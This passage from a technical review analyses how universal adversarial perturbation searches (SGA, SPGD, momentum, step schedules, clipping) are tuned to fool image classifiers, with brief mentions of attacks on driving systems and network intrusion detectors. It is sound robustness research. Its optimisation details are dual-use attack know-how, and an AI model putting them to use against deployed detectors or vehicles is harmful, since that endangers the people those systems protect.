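2. Draw a small batch from the 250 images and compute its mean gradient at the trial pattern.
3. Add this raw gradient to G. Move the trial pattern by one signed step and clip it.
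4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of M times.
5. Discard the trial pattern and update the real one: δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(G), −ε, ε).

The signed trial steps only determine where to measure the next gradient. The real pattern moves once, by the sign of the summed gradients, so a tiny gradient entry can no longer cancel a large one.

If the trial pattern stayed still, G would approximate the gradient of the large batch, and SGA would reduce to SPGD. The trial steps let SGA collect gradients along a path ahead of the current pattern. Drawing the same images repeatedly cannot remove the error from having only 250 of them. With |μ|/σ = 0.05, that error alone gives a wrong sign 21% of the time, however large M is. Any advantage over SPGD with the same large batch must therefore come mostly from measuring gradients at several points along the path.

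The small batches contained one image for AlexNet, two for GoogLeNet, and ten for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Liu and colleagues set M so that the search processed the equivalent of each large batch twice for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and four times for the other networks.

### The reported gains and their cost

The best-known result is a mean fooling ratio of 95.93% across five networks, with each pattern tested on the network it was made for. The best rival in the same table is AT-UAP, a 2022 method that combines universal attacks with attacks on single images, with a mean of 94.88%. But Liu and colleagues took the rivals' figures from the original papers, so the lead of about one point may reflect differences in images, model weights or tuning.

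The 95.93% result also includes the effect of momentum, since it matches the figures for SGA with momentum elsewhere in the paper. Averages of the paper's results over all five networks show the effects of the two changes separately. The second column covers the 20 cases in which a pattern made for one network is used to attack another.

| Method | Fooling ratio on the network attacked | Fooling ratio on the other four networks |
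|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 92.8% | 56.1% |
| SPGD with momentum | 95.2% | 58.6% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| SGA with momentum | 95.9% | 63.9% |

On the attacked network, adding momentum to SPGD provides three quarters of the total improvement and already gives a higher mean than AT-UAP. SGA's advantage is clearer in transfer to other networks, where it gains 5.9 points over SPGD, compared with 2.5 from adding momentum. SGA does not always beat even plain SPGD, since both changed about 90.7% of labels on GoogLeNet itself.

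SPGD and SGA make the same number of outer updates in the comparison, but SGA requires more computation. SPGD uses 250 input gradients per update, while SGA uses 500 for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and 1,000 for the other networks. Over 20 passes, SPGD uses 200,000 input gradients and SGA uses 400,000 or 800,000. In their supplementary material, Liu and colleagues report that SPGD took 25 minutes on VGG-16 and SGA took 73 minutes, and they attribute the difference to the extra gradients. They consider the extra time negligible because the search runs only once for each pattern.

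One control for SGA's extra computation took the same inner steps but kept the final trial pattern instead of using the summed gradient. It did markedly worse, which is good evidence that summing gradients before taking the sign works better than taking a long series of signed steps on small batches. The control doesn't show what SPGD would achieve with batches of 250 and two to four times as many passes. That run would need no more computation than SGA and would directly test the gain in transfer.

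Zhang, Xu and colleagues later reran both methods. Over the same 20 transfer cases, SPGD again averaged 56.1% and SGA averaged 61.2%, so the rerun reproduced most of SGA's gain. But for patterns made on AlexNet, SPGD transferred slightly better than SGA, at 52.8% against 51.6%, whereas it had reached only 46.5% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The two papers differed more on patterns made on AlexNet and VGG-16 together. SGA's advantage, averaged over six networks, was 2.2 points in the original and 6.9 in the rerun, mainly because SPGD scored 74.1% in the original and 67.3% in the rerun. Small differences between methods are hard to interpret when the baseline varies by about seven points.

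SGA uses less memory than SPGD because it processes fewer images at once. On VGG-16, Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured about 10 gigabytes for SGA and 20 for SPGD.

### Momentum as a cheaper average

Momentum also averages gradients before taking the sign, but reuses those from earlier updates:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g
δ ← δ + α·sign(m).

Bernstein and colleagues use this rule to train networks and call it Signum. For β = 0.9 and a constant expected gradient, the running average has the same variance as a mean over 19 independent batches. With a batch size of 16, it is about as precise as a mean over 304 inputs, and for |μ|/σ = 0.05 the chance of a wrong sign falls from 42% to 19%. The search has to store one more pattern but doesn't have to compute any extra gradients.

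The older gradients in a running average were computed at earlier versions of δ, so they may no longer be accurate for the current one. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Errors also last longer, because successive averages share most of their gradients.

Deng and Karam's enhanced universal PGD (UPGD), from *Universal Adversarial Attack via Enhanced Projected Gradient Descent*, is an early use of momentum for universal perturbations. UPGD keeps the loop of the original DeepFool search, replaces DeepFool with PGD, and adds momentum. In a later study of texture recognition, Deng and Karam compared UPGD with the signed batch search, using batches of 32. The table gives the mean fooling ratio over four networks for each collection of texture or material images.

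| Dataset | Images used in the search | Signed batch search | UPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINC | 5,750 | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| GTOS | 9,381 | 68.3% | 76.4% |
| DTD | 1,880 | 79.5% | 78.7% |
| 4DLF | 360 | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| FMD | 300 | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| KTH | 231 | 75.6% | 78.4% |

The two methods have almost the same average fooling ratio over the six datasets, 81.9% for the signed batch search and 81.8% for UPGD. Deng and Karam tuned UPGD's settings to maximise its fooling ratio but used default settings for the other attacks, so the comparison favours UPGD. Its large lead on GTOS comes mainly from one network, ResNet, on which the ratio rose from 51.8% to 78.0%. Its large deficit on FMD was measured on only 100 test images.

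These results provide little evidence about the effect of momentum alone, because UPGD also changes the loop and the step schedule. Liu and colleagues better isolate that effect by comparing SPGD with and without momentum, and they found that momentum helped on all five networks. It helps SGA less reliably. Momentum raised SGA's averages in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but it slightly lowered them in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' rerun with patterns made on two networks, with both 500 and 10,000 training images.

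### How many training inputs does a search need?

Larger batches and momentum reduce the noise within a training set, but neither can correct a set that differs from the wider population of inputs. The mean gradient over n training inputs only estimates the population mean, and its sign is wrong with probability Φ(−√n·|μ|/σ). For |μ|/σ = 0.05, this probability is 13% with 500 inputs, 6% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000. For a weaker coordinate with |μ|/σ = 0.01, it is still 16% with 10,000 inputs, but such a coordinate adds less to the loss. Extra data should therefore help a lot at first and then make little difference.

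Shafahi and colleagues attacked Inception-V3 with perturbations made from different numbers of ImageNet images. The attack became much stronger once the set had more images than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They made 100 passes over the set of 500 images, 40 over the sets of 1,000 and 2,000, and 10 over larger sets. This kept the total number of input gradients between 40,000 and 80,000 for sets of up to 5,000 images, so the weaker perturbations from small sets probably weren't due to too few updates.

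The number of classes may not be the cause either, since the wrong-sign formula doesn't include it and still predicts a large improvement over the same range. However, Deng and Karam's results are consistent with an effect of classes. At least one attack exceeded 80% on every texture dataset, even with 231 images for the 11 classes of KTH. KTH therefore had 21 images per class, whereas 500 ImageNet images provide one for every two classes. But texture images may be easier to attack, and Deng and Karam also used random crops and flips to enlarge their three smallest sets. An ImageNet experiment that varied the number of classes and the number of images separately could distinguish these explanations.

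Liu and colleagues found that SGA's advantage on the attacked network was much larger with little data. With 500 images, the mean fooling ratio over five networks was 63.0% for SPGD and 78.6% for SGA. On ResNet-152, the ratios were 23.4% and 52.1%. SPGD may have done poorly partly because it made few updates. If these runs kept the usual 20 passes, 500 images in batches of 250 gave only 40 updates, compared with 800 for the full set of 10,000. Shafahi and colleagues' longer schedule for small sets would be a fairer baseline.

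### Improvements since SGA

The main successor to SGA is DM-UAP, a method by Zhang, Xu and colleagues that adjusts the network and the images before each update. The next table shows the fooling ratio averaged over all 25 combinations of the network used in the search and the network attacked.

| Method | 10,000 training images | 500 training images |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 63.2% | 37.8% |
| AT-UAP | 65.1% | 56.3% |
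| SGA | 67.9% | 53.9% |
| DM-UAP | 70.6% | 66.0% |

DM-UAP leads SGA by 2.7 points with 10,000 images and by 12.1 with 500. With 500 images, it comes close to what SGA achieves with 10,000. On the attacked network itself, however, DM-UAP's mean with plentiful data is 95.92%, practically the same as the 95.93% that Liu and colleagues reported for SGA with momentum.

The improvement again takes more computation. On VGG-16, DM-UAP ran for 2 hours 21 minutes, SGA for 1 hour 29 minutes and SPGD for 28 minutes. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested their method without adjusting the weights or images, it did worse, so the switch from signed steps to Adam does not by itself explain the gain.

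Bouzidi and colleagues face the same trade-off in their attack on driving systems. Their convergence analysis assumes that a gradient accumulated over B samples has a variance of at most σ²/B. Doubling B halves this bound but also doubles the computation for each update.

The plain signed update is still used as a baseline. *CIVA* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that act on what they see, includes a universal attack that applies this update to batches of recorded observations, without momentum or aggregation.

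## How large should each step be, and should it shrink?

A larger batch makes a signed step more likely to go in the right direction, but the step still moves every coordinate by α. If α is too large, the pattern keeps overshooting its best values, and if α is too small, the search ends before the pattern reaches them. Published step sizes are hard to compare directly because papers use different budgets and numbers of steps, but dividing each step size by its budget ε puts them on one scale.

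### Step size and total travel

The relative step size is α/ε. The total travel is the sum of all step sizes divided by ε, or Kα/ε for K steps of constant size α. This is how far a coordinate would move, in units of ε, if every step went in the same direction without clipping.

The step size relative to ε determines which values each coordinate of a pattern can take. If the search starts at zero, steps of ε allow only −ε, 0 and ε. Steps of ε/10 allow 21 values, but a coordinate then needs ten steps in the same direction to get from zero to its limit, and twenty to cross from one limit to the other.

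Total travel determines which of those values a coordinate can reach. If it is below 1, a coordinate that starts at zero cannot reach either limit, even if its gradient never changes sign. Total travel must be at least 2 for a coordinate to be able to reach either limit from any starting point.

If the search starts at zero and the budget is a multiple of 1/255, the common step size α = 1/255 (for pixel values between 0 and 1) keeps every entry of the pattern at a whole number of pixel levels. Saving the perturbed image with 8 bits per value then leaves the pattern unchanged, whereas a pattern made with shrinking steps has to be rounded.

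### Settings in published searches

The table lists searches that use signed batch updates. An arrow connects the first and last step sizes when the step size shrinks. Mummadi and colleagues repeated their search at ten budgets to find the smallest one that worked, and their figures in the table describe the search at a single budget.

| Search | α/ε | Steps | Total travel | Batch size | Input gradients |
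|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, SPGD on ImageNet | 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 250 | 200,000 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 160 | 20 | 128 | 20,000 |
| Mummadi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 → 0.00065 | 200 | 4 | 16 | 3,200 |
| Mummadi and colleagues, 200 ImageNet classes | 0.25 → 0.16 | 20 | 4 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Mummadi and colleagues, targeted, Cityscapes | 0.023 → 0.0031 | 200 | 2 | 5 | 1,000 |

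Most of the searches start with a step between a tenth and a quarter of the budget. They differ far more in total travel, which ranges from 2 to 80. The two ImageNet searches compute the same number of input gradients, but one takes 800 steps and the other takes 20.

The CIFAR-10 search of Mummadi and colleagues was small: 200 batches of 16 images, or 3,200 in total, which is less than one pass over their 5,000 validation images. This matters because their robustness figures are only upper bounds. Their undefended ResNet-20 misclassified 75% of images only once the maximum change reached 14.9, while Shafahi and colleagues had a WideResNet misclassifying 86% at a budget of 8. The comparison is inconclusive because the networks differ, but a longer search might well have lowered the 14.9 figure.

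Shafahi and colleagues also attacked ImageNet networks with α/ε = 0.1 and ten passes over 5,000 images. They don't give the batch size, but if it was 128, as on CIFAR-10, the total travel was about 40.

Co and colleagues' paper cannot be placed in the table because it gives no step size, step decay, batch size or number of passes. They made patterns for budgets from 2 to 12 and report fooling rates above 90% at a budget of 10 on all four of their ResNet-50 networks. If they used the same α for every budget, α/ε was six times as large at the smallest budget as at the largest, and part of the rise in fooling rates with the budget could come from this difference in relative step size.

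### What a constant step leaves behind

A signed step of constant size can't settle on the best value, because its length doesn't shrink with the gradient. Suppose a coordinate starts at zero, its best value is 0.437ε, and the gradients are exact. With steps of 0.1ε, it reaches 0.4ε and then alternates between 0.5ε and 0.4ε. With steps of 0.01ε, it ends up alternating between 0.43ε and 0.44ε, and with steps of ε, it alternates between 0 and ε.

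The average shortfall in loss depends on how sharply the loss curves. If the loss falls by hd²/2 at a distance d from the best value, alternating around that value with step size α lowers the loss by between hα²/8 and hα²/4 on average. Halving α therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter.

Many coordinates may have no such interior optimum. In the single-image attacks of Yang and colleagues, 87% of pixel values were at their limits after seven signed steps. Coarse steps can push values to the limits even when their optimum lies elsewhere, so the share with an optimum at the limit could be lower. For those coordinates, exact gradients would move the value to its limit and keep it there at any step size, but batch noise moves it away.

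The next table is for a coordinate that belongs at ε and whose expected gradient is 0.05 times the gradient's standard deviation between inputs. It uses the wrong-sign probabilities calculated earlier for batches of 16 and 250. "Steps needed" is the number of steps from zero to ε at the average speed, ignoring clipping, and "shortfall" is the long-run average distance from ε.

| α/ε | Steps needed, batch 16 | Shortfall, batch 16 | Steps needed, batch 250 | Shortfall, batch 250 |
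|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.79ε | 2 | 0.31ε |
| 1/2 | 13 | 0.69ε | 4 | 0.18ε |
| 1/10 | 63 | 0.26ε | 18 | 0.04ε |
| 1/100 | 631 | 0.03ε | 175 | 0.004ε |

With batches of 16, a noisy coordinate needs a total travel (the summed length of its steps) of 6.3 to reach its limit, whatever the step size. With batches of 250, it needs about 1.8. Whether the coordinate reaches its limit therefore depends on total travel and batch size, and how closely it stays there depends on α/ε.

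By this measure, the SPGD settings of Liu and colleagues allow ample travel, since a total of 80 with batches of 250 is enough even for coordinates whose expected gradient is only a thousandth of its standard deviation. The CIFAR-10 settings of Mummadi and colleagues allow much less. With batches of 16 and a total travel of 4, the coordinate in the table would move only 0.63ε on average. Their Cityscapes search has even less travel and smaller batches, but each street scene contributes over half a million pixel labels to the loss, so its gradient may be less noisy.

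Large steps cover the distance quickly and small steps hold the position, which is the practical case for starting large and shrinking.

### A schedule with a fixed total travel

Mummadi and colleagues shrink the step by a constant factor γ each time and choose the total travel, β, in advance. Their schedule follows from those two requirements. Let the steps be α_k = cγ^k for k = 0, …, K − 1. For them to add up to βε, the constant must be c = βε/Σγ^j, with j running over the same range, which gives

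α_k = βεγ^k / Σγ^j.

The sum of a geometric series is (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ), so the first step is βε(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^K). The CIFAR-10 experiments used K = 200, γ = 0.975 and β = 4. Since 0.975^200 is about 0.0063, the first step is 4ε × 0.025/0.9937, or about 0.10ε. The last step is 0.975^199 times the first, or about 0.00065ε.

Tying the step size to ε suits the robustness measure, which uses a binary search over budgets from 0 to 255. With 200 steps of one pixel level each, the total travel would have been 25 times the budget at a budget of 8, but less than 1.6 times the budget at 127.5, the midpoint of the interval. The search for a perturbation would have been weakest at large budgets, and a failure there would have sent the binary search in the wrong direction.

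The CIFAR-10 schedule uses half of its total travel in about 27 steps, after which a coordinate at one limit can no longer reach the other. After about 54 steps the remaining travel is ε, just enough to move a coordinate from zero to a limit. The last 100 steps can move a coordinate by at most 0.29ε in total. The first quarter of the search, which uses fewer than 900 input gradients, therefore largely determines which pixels the pattern brightens and which it darkens. At a budget of 14.9, the final step is about a hundredth of a pixel level.

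The same γ has a very different effect when K is small. On the ImageNet subset, with γ = 0.975 and 20 steps, the step falls only from 0.25ε to 0.16ε, so it stays large and close to constant. This is reasonable with batches of 10,000, because few signs are wrong, but a pixel value with an interior optimum would still change by more than one level per step at the end of the search. On Cityscapes, by contrast, γ = 0.99 over 200 steps shrinks the step by a factor of about seven.

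Bouzidi and colleagues use cosine annealing for their adversarial patch: the learning rate falls from its starting value to about zero along half a cosine wave. The same schedule would work for signed steps. The total distance traveled would be half that of a constant step at the starting value, and the steps would stay large for longer than under the geometric schedule on CIFAR-10, so the search could still correct early mistakes later in the run.

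None of these papers compares its schedule with a constant step in an otherwise identical universal search.

### A comparison of step sizes on intrusion detectors

The closest published test comes from network security. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that label each network connection as benign or malicious from 76 features, such as the number and total size of its packets. They sought one fixed change to the features that would make malicious connections look benign, and measured success by the false negative rate, the share of malicious connections that the detector labels benign.

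They tried steps of ε, ε/5, ε/10 and ε/20. They also tried a decreasing scheme of 30 passes over the data, with steps of ε/5 for the first ten passes, ε/10 for the next ten and ε/20 for the last ten. The best choice differed by method:

- For a plain universal attack used as a baseline, the decreasing scheme worked best.
- For PCC_UAP, which makes a network's internal response to the perturbed input resemble its response to the perturbation alone, the best step was ε/10.
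- For their own method, which pushes each perturbed input as far past the decision boundary as it can, ε/5 and the full ε worked about equally well.

The results appear only as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. But the curves show that no single step size suits every objective, even with the same data, detector and budget.

This also affects the paper's main experiments, in which every method takes full steps of ε. Zhang and colleagues used the same step for every method so that they would be comparing the attacks rather than their tuning. But the full step was among the best settings for their own method and not the best for either baseline, so this choice favored their method. In that comparison, PCC_UAP caught up with their method at a budget of 0.09, where both reached a false negative rate of 0.72, and fell behind at larger budgets. They also repeated the comparison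 with each method at its best step, and their method still led.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about signed batch updates, because the search handles one connection at a time, skips those whose label has already changed, and takes steps of fixed ℓ2 length along the gradient. If the pattern already has length ε and a full step of length ε points less than 120 degrees away from it, the projected pattern points exactly halfway between the two directions. A single connection can therefore turn the whole pattern by up to 60 degrees, but it doesn't force each feature to one of three values as a full signed step would. A step of ε/10 turns the pattern by at most 6 degrees, so the result reflects many more connections.

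The search used 600 connections and could update the pattern once for each in every pass, so even steps of ε/20 could add up to a total movement of 30ε per pass. The differences between step sizes probably come more from how strongly the most recent connections influence the pattern than from small steps failing to move it far enough.

### What convergence theory guarantees

If we assume that the loss is smooth, theory can separate the effects of travel, step size and batch size. Let F again be the mean loss that the search raises, and g its gradient. Suppose that when each coordinate of δ moves by at most r, the absolute changes in the coordinates of g add up to at most Lr, where the constant L measures curvature.

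A search inside a box also needs a suitable measure of how far it is from finished. The size of the gradient won't do, because at a good pattern many coordinates sit at their limits with gradients that still point outward. Define instead

G = Σⱼ rⱼ|gⱼ|,

where rⱼ is the fraction of a full step that coordinate j can take in the direction of its gradient before clipping stops it. G is zero exactly when no coordinate with a non-zero gradient has room left to follow it.

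The argument then takes three steps.

1. With exact signs, a clipped step raises F by at least αG − Lα²/2. The first part is the linear gain, and the second is the most that curvature can take away.
2. With batch gradients, some signs are wrong. The bound of Bernstein and colleagues limits the probability for coordinate j to σⱼ/(√B·|gⱼ|), so on average the wrong signs cost no more than (2α/√B)Σσⱼ.
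3. Over the whole search, F cannot rise by more than Δ, the difference between its highest value in the box and its value at the start. Adding up the gains and dividing by the sum of the steps gives a limit on G.

With T for the total travel, the result is

average of G ≤ Δ/(εT) + Lα/2 + (2/√B)Σσⱼ.

In this bound, more travel reduces the term for the distance still to cover, smaller steps reduce the term for overshooting, and only larger batches reduce the noise term. With small batches, the bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the search gets close to a point where it should stop, however long it runs and however small its steps become.

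This also explains why Bernstein and colleagues set the batch size B equal to the number of steps K in their main theorem. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/√K and B grows in proportion to K, all three terms shrink together. For a search of 800 steps, this rule would require batches of 800 and 640,000 input gradients in total, about three times as many as SPGD used in the table.

For a given number of steps and total travel, the bound favours equal steps over shrinking ones. If the steps vary, the overshooting term becomes (L/2)Σα_k²/Σα_k, which is smallest when all the steps are equal. The CIFAR-10 schedule of Mummadi and colleagues has the same overshooting term as a constant step of 0.051ε, while 200 equal steps with the same total travel would each be 0.02ε.

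But the bound describes an average over the whole search, whereas an attacker uses the final pattern. Large early steps raise the average, but they don't harm the final pattern if later steps correct them. A shrinking schedule also works for a wider range of problems, because choosing the best constant step requires knowing L and Δ, which are unknown for deep networks.

### A guarantee for a different algorithm

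Shafahi and colleagues list convergence guarantees among the advantages of their search, correctly noting that these require a decreasing learning rate. The guarantees also require ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so they don't cover the paper's experiments, which use the sign of the gradient with a constant step of 1 unless they say otherwise.

Convergence proofs for ordinary stochastic gradient descent don't carry over to this method, more because it takes the sign of the gradient than because its step is constant. Those proofs assume that the batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, so that errors cancel as the steps shrink. The sign of the batch gradient lacks this property, and when batches are small and gradients are skewed, the average step can point the wrong way. Smaller steps then only make a coordinate drift more slowly towards the wrong limit and stay closer to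 it once there.

Signed steps can also fail with exact gradients if the loss has a sharp ridge. Take a pattern with two entries, each limited to between −1 and 1, and let the search maximise

0.1(δ₁ + δ₂) − |δ₁ − δ₂|.

The best pattern is (1, 1), with a value of 0.2. The gradient is (−0.9, 1.1) when δ₁ is larger than δ₂ and (1.1, −0.9) when it is smaller, so every signed step raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount. If the search starts at (0.3, 0), the sum of the entries stays at 0.3. Shrinking steps bring the search to (0.15, 0.15), where it stalls at a value of 0.03. Plain gradient steps of 0.1 would raise the sum by 0.02 each time and approach the corner after about 85 steps.

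A larger batch would not help here either, because there is no noise. Averaging successive gradients before taking the sign can help, because the two gradients average to (0.1, 0.1), which points up the ridge. This may be another reason momentum improved SPGD. Networks built from piecewise linear units have kinks like this, and so does a capped loss, but how often a universal search gets stuck on one is unknown.

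Even for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the classical step-size conditions are a poor guide to a search of practical length. They require the steps to have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. A constant step violates the second condition, and the schedule of Mummadi and colleagues violates the first because its total travel is fixed at β. Steps of 0.1ε/(k + 1) satisfy both, but after 800 of them the total travel is only 0.73ε, so no coordinate that started at zero can have reached its limit.

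### A theorem about Adam, and its assumptions

Bouzidi and colleagues state a convergence theorem specifically for universal perturbations, with Adam as the optimiser. For a learning rate η, gradients accumulated over B samples and cosine annealing over E epochs, it says that the smallest squared gradient norm in any epoch is at most of the order of

Δ/(ηE) + ηLσ²/B,

where L is now the curvature constant for the ℓ2 norm. They give no proof. Besides the variance bound of σ²/B, the theorem assumes a smooth loss and a projection onto the ℓ∞ ball after each step.

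The theorem cannot be right as stated, because the projection can hold the search at a limit where the gradient is not zero. Suppose δ is a single coordinate between −ε and ε, and the loss to be maximised is δ itself. The gradient is 1 everywhere and has no noise, so L and σ are both zero, and the bound falls towards zero as E grows. The search correctly moves to ε and stays there, but the squared norm of the gradient remains 1. The theorem would need a measure that, like G, ignores gradients that point past a limit.

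The attack's loss does not fit the smoothness assumption either. Two of its three parts contain the absolute value of the planned path's sideways displacement, and one of these also contains its maximum over time. An absolute value has a kink at zero, and zero displacement means driving straight ahead, which is a common plan. Smoothing these functions would remove the kinks but would create high curvature near zero.

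The variance assumption is reasonable for independent samples, but Bouzidi and colleagues average over scenes from the same drive, which resemble each other. They also randomly rotate, shift and rescale the patch, using one random sample per step. If all the scenes in a step share that transformation, accumulating more scenes doesn't reduce the noise it adds.

Their advice on batch size is also stronger than the formula requires. They shrink η as 1/√E and grow B as √E, so the first term shrinks as 1/√E and the noise term as 1/E. With a constant B, both terms would shrink as 1/√E, which gives the same overall rate with far fewer gradients.

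### Steps that adapt during the search

A search can change its step size when progress stalls instead of following a schedule. Auto-PGD does this for attacks on single inputs, so the user doesn't have to choose α. It is part of AutoAttack, a collection of attacks for testing robustness. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* describes Auto-PGD as ordinary PGD with automatic step-size control, oscillation detection and restarts.

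Even when the step size is set automatically, the attack's results depend on its loss and how it starts. Al-Najjar and Jelasity kept the automatic step rule and changed only these two things. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 70.28%. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to a loss based on the differences between raw scores, with a few stabilising steps in between, reduced it to 67.44% in almost the same time. The targeted version, which is run against several classes in turn, reached 67.29% but took seven times as long. On a CIFAR-100 network, changing the loss and starting procedure lowered accuracy by five points. These experiments don't include a version with fixed steps, so they don't show how much the adaptive rule itself contributes.

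A universal search can't use the rule unchanged, because successive losses come from different inputs. When an attack works on a single input, a fall in the loss after a step shows that the step went too far. In a batch search, the loss may fall only because the new batch is harder to fool. With batches of 250, the difference between two batches' mean losses has a standard deviation about 9% as large as that of individual losses. Late in a search, this variation can easily exceed the gain from one step.

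Measuring the loss on a fixed set of inputs would avoid this problem by removing most of the variation between batches. After every pass, the search could measure the mean loss on the same 1,000 images and halve α if the loss has stopped rising. It would then return the best pattern found instead of the last. For a search over 10,000 images, the extra forward passes would add less than a tenth to the computation. No one appears to have published a test of such a rule for signed universal searches.

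The same fixed set can show whether a finished search used a suitable step. One can continue the search for a few passes with α unchanged, and separately with α halved. If only the smaller step improves the result, the pattern was oscillating. If both improve it, the search stopped before the pattern had moved far enough.

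## What is being clipped, and what does each kind of clipping do?

A search has to clip at any step size, and papers use "clip" for four different operations. For example, Liu and colleagues use "Clip" for keeping the pattern within its budget, but their "clipped" cross-entropy limits the loss of a single input.

| What the search clips | Operation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern δ | Replace δ by the nearest allowed pattern | Enforce the budget ε |
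| The perturbed input x + δ | Raise values below 0 to 0 and lower values above 255 to 255 | Keep the image valid |
| The loss of one input | Replace L by min(L, β) | Stop a few inputs from dominating the mean |
| The gradient | Shrink or truncate large gradients | Limit the effect of large values |

### Projecting the pattern onto its budget

Projection replaces δ with the allowed pattern z that minimises Σⱼ(zⱼ − δⱼ)². Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate has its own limit, so projection clips each one separately. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, write this as min(ε, max(δⱼ, −ε)).

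An ℓ2 budget sets a single limit, ε, on the length of the whole perturbation δ. If δ is longer than ε, projection replaces it with the nearest vector z of length ε. The squared distance between them is ε² + ‖δ‖₂² − 2z·δ, which is smallest when z points in the same direction as δ, so projection multiplies every coordinate by ε/‖δ‖₂. Lei and colleagues project after every plain gradient step in their attack on channel decoders.

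Zhang and colleagues give a different rule, δ ← εδ/‖δ‖ₚ, which they call "norm projection". With the ℓ∞ norm, it divides the whole pattern by its largest absolute entry and multiplies the result by ε. The table shows all three rules applied with a budget of 10.

| Rule | δ = (12, 3, −4) | δ = (6, 3, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ projection | (10, 3, −4) | (6, 3, −2) |
| ℓ2 projection | (9.2, 2.3, −3.1) | (6, 3, −2) |
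| Rescaling by the largest entry | (10, 2.5, −3.3) | (10, 5, −3.3) |

The rescaling rule changes patterns that are already within the budget, so it isn't a projection. Zhang and colleagues use it with Adam, whose first step from zero moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by the learning rate. Rescaling then moves all of these coordinates to ±ε, so the first iteration uses the full budget. With their learning rate of 0.005 and a budget of 0.039, a coordinate that moves outward from its limit reaches 0.044, and rescaling then shrinks the whole pattern by 11%. This shrinking makes coordinates whose gradients have no steady sign drift back towards zero, whereas ℓ∞ projection would leave them unchanged.

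Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, give the same rescaling rule for their experiments. They also describe GD-UAP, a search that can work without training images. The pattern in GD-UAP exceeded the budget so quickly that the method's designers chose to halve it after each iteration. Halving keeps the relative sizes of the entries and gives every coordinate room to change again.

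### Clipping after every step or only at the end

Suppose ε = 3α and a coordinate starting at zero gets six positive steps, then four negative ones. The table gives its position in multiples of α.

| After step | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip after every step | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Clip only at the end | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Without regular clipping, the coordinate takes three steps to get back to its limit. The delay can be far longer in a real search. With steps of ε/10, a coordinate whose first 400 signs agree reaches 40ε and takes another 390 steps to return to ε.

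Which final value is better depends on why the sign changed. If the pattern had moved to a region where the gradient really is negative, regular clipping let the coordinate respond in time. If the last four batches were unrepresentative, the unclipped total is better, since six of the ten signs were positive.

The stronger objection to clipping only at the end is that the search computes its gradients outside the budget, where the network may respond quite differently. The final clip then moves δ to a point that the search never tested. Yang and colleagues keep an unclipped copy but avoid this problem by computing every gradient at the clipped perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues, Mummadi and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all clip the pattern itself after every update.

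### Keeping the perturbed image in range

Adding 10 to a pixel value of 250 gives 260, which an 8-bit image can't store. Clipping the sum to 255 changes the pixel by only 5, half the intended amount. Clipping also affects the search. The derivative of the clipping function is 1 between the limits and 0 beyond them, so a saturated pixel passes no gradient back to δ.

The missing gradient can hide useful information. If a pixel is pure white in one image and the pattern currently brightens it, that image contributes nothing to the mean gradient at that position, even if darkening the pixel would raise the image's loss. It contributes there again only after other images push δⱼ below zero.

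Clipping to the valid pixel range removes little of the pattern for most photographs. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 255, a pattern of ±10 would saturate about 4% of them and lose about 2% of its average size. But if half the values in an overexposed photograph were 255, and half of the pattern's entries at those values were positive, clipping would remove a quarter of the pattern's entries completely. Very bright and very dark images therefore influence the pattern less and are less affected by it.

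Handwritten digits are an extreme case because most of each image is pure black. Shafahi and colleagues attacked MNIST with a budget of 76.5 and cut accuracy from 99.3% to 5.7%. If the software clips the images, negative entries have no effect on a black background, so the perturbation can only brighten the background and darken the strokes.

An attack on a single image x can include the pixel limits in its bounds on the perturbation, so that δⱼ ranges from max(−ε, −xⱼ) to min(ε, 255 − xⱼ). A universal perturbation would have to satisfy these bounds for every image at once. If one image had a white pixel at position j and another had a black one, δⱼ would have to be 0. It is therefore more practical to clip each perturbed image separately.

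The published algorithms of Shafahi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues enforce the budget but not the pixel range, though their code may enforce both. Weng and colleagues mention range clipping for attacks in which a second network generates the pattern. Without range clipping, a search partly optimises the pattern for pixel values that cannot occur in a saved image.

Pixel limits are the simplest constraint on the perturbed input. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) considers universal perturbations under general constraints of the form q(x) ≤ b, which can link several features. In network traffic, for example, the total number of bytes must be at least the number of packets times the minimum packet size. Clipping each feature separately doesn't guarantee such a constraint.

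### How much weight each input gets

Capping the loss changes which inputs determine the mean gradient. Without a cap, an input's weight is 1 − p_y in an untargeted search and 1 − p_t in a targeted one. The weight comes from the derivatives of the cross-entropy. For class y, these are p_y − 1 for its raw score z_y and pₖ for each other class's score zₖ, and the other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y.

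| Probability p of class y or t | Loss −log p | Weight 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
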